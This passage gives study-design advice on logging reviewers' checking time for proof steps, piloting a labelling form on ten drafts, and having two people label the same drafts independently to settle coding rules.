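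If the reviewer has to check step 5 again after repairing step 4, the second check also counts as checking time. For a computer-checked proof, one row can cover all the steps the computer verified, with separate rows for the statement, exposition and credit.

Ten drafts of one kind are enough to test the form, but too few to estimate the average saving precisely. Two people should label the same two or three drafts independently. If one marks a claim as corrected where the other marks it as replaced, they can agree on a clearer rule before the main study. They should also do a few similar tasks by hand to check the baseline estimates.
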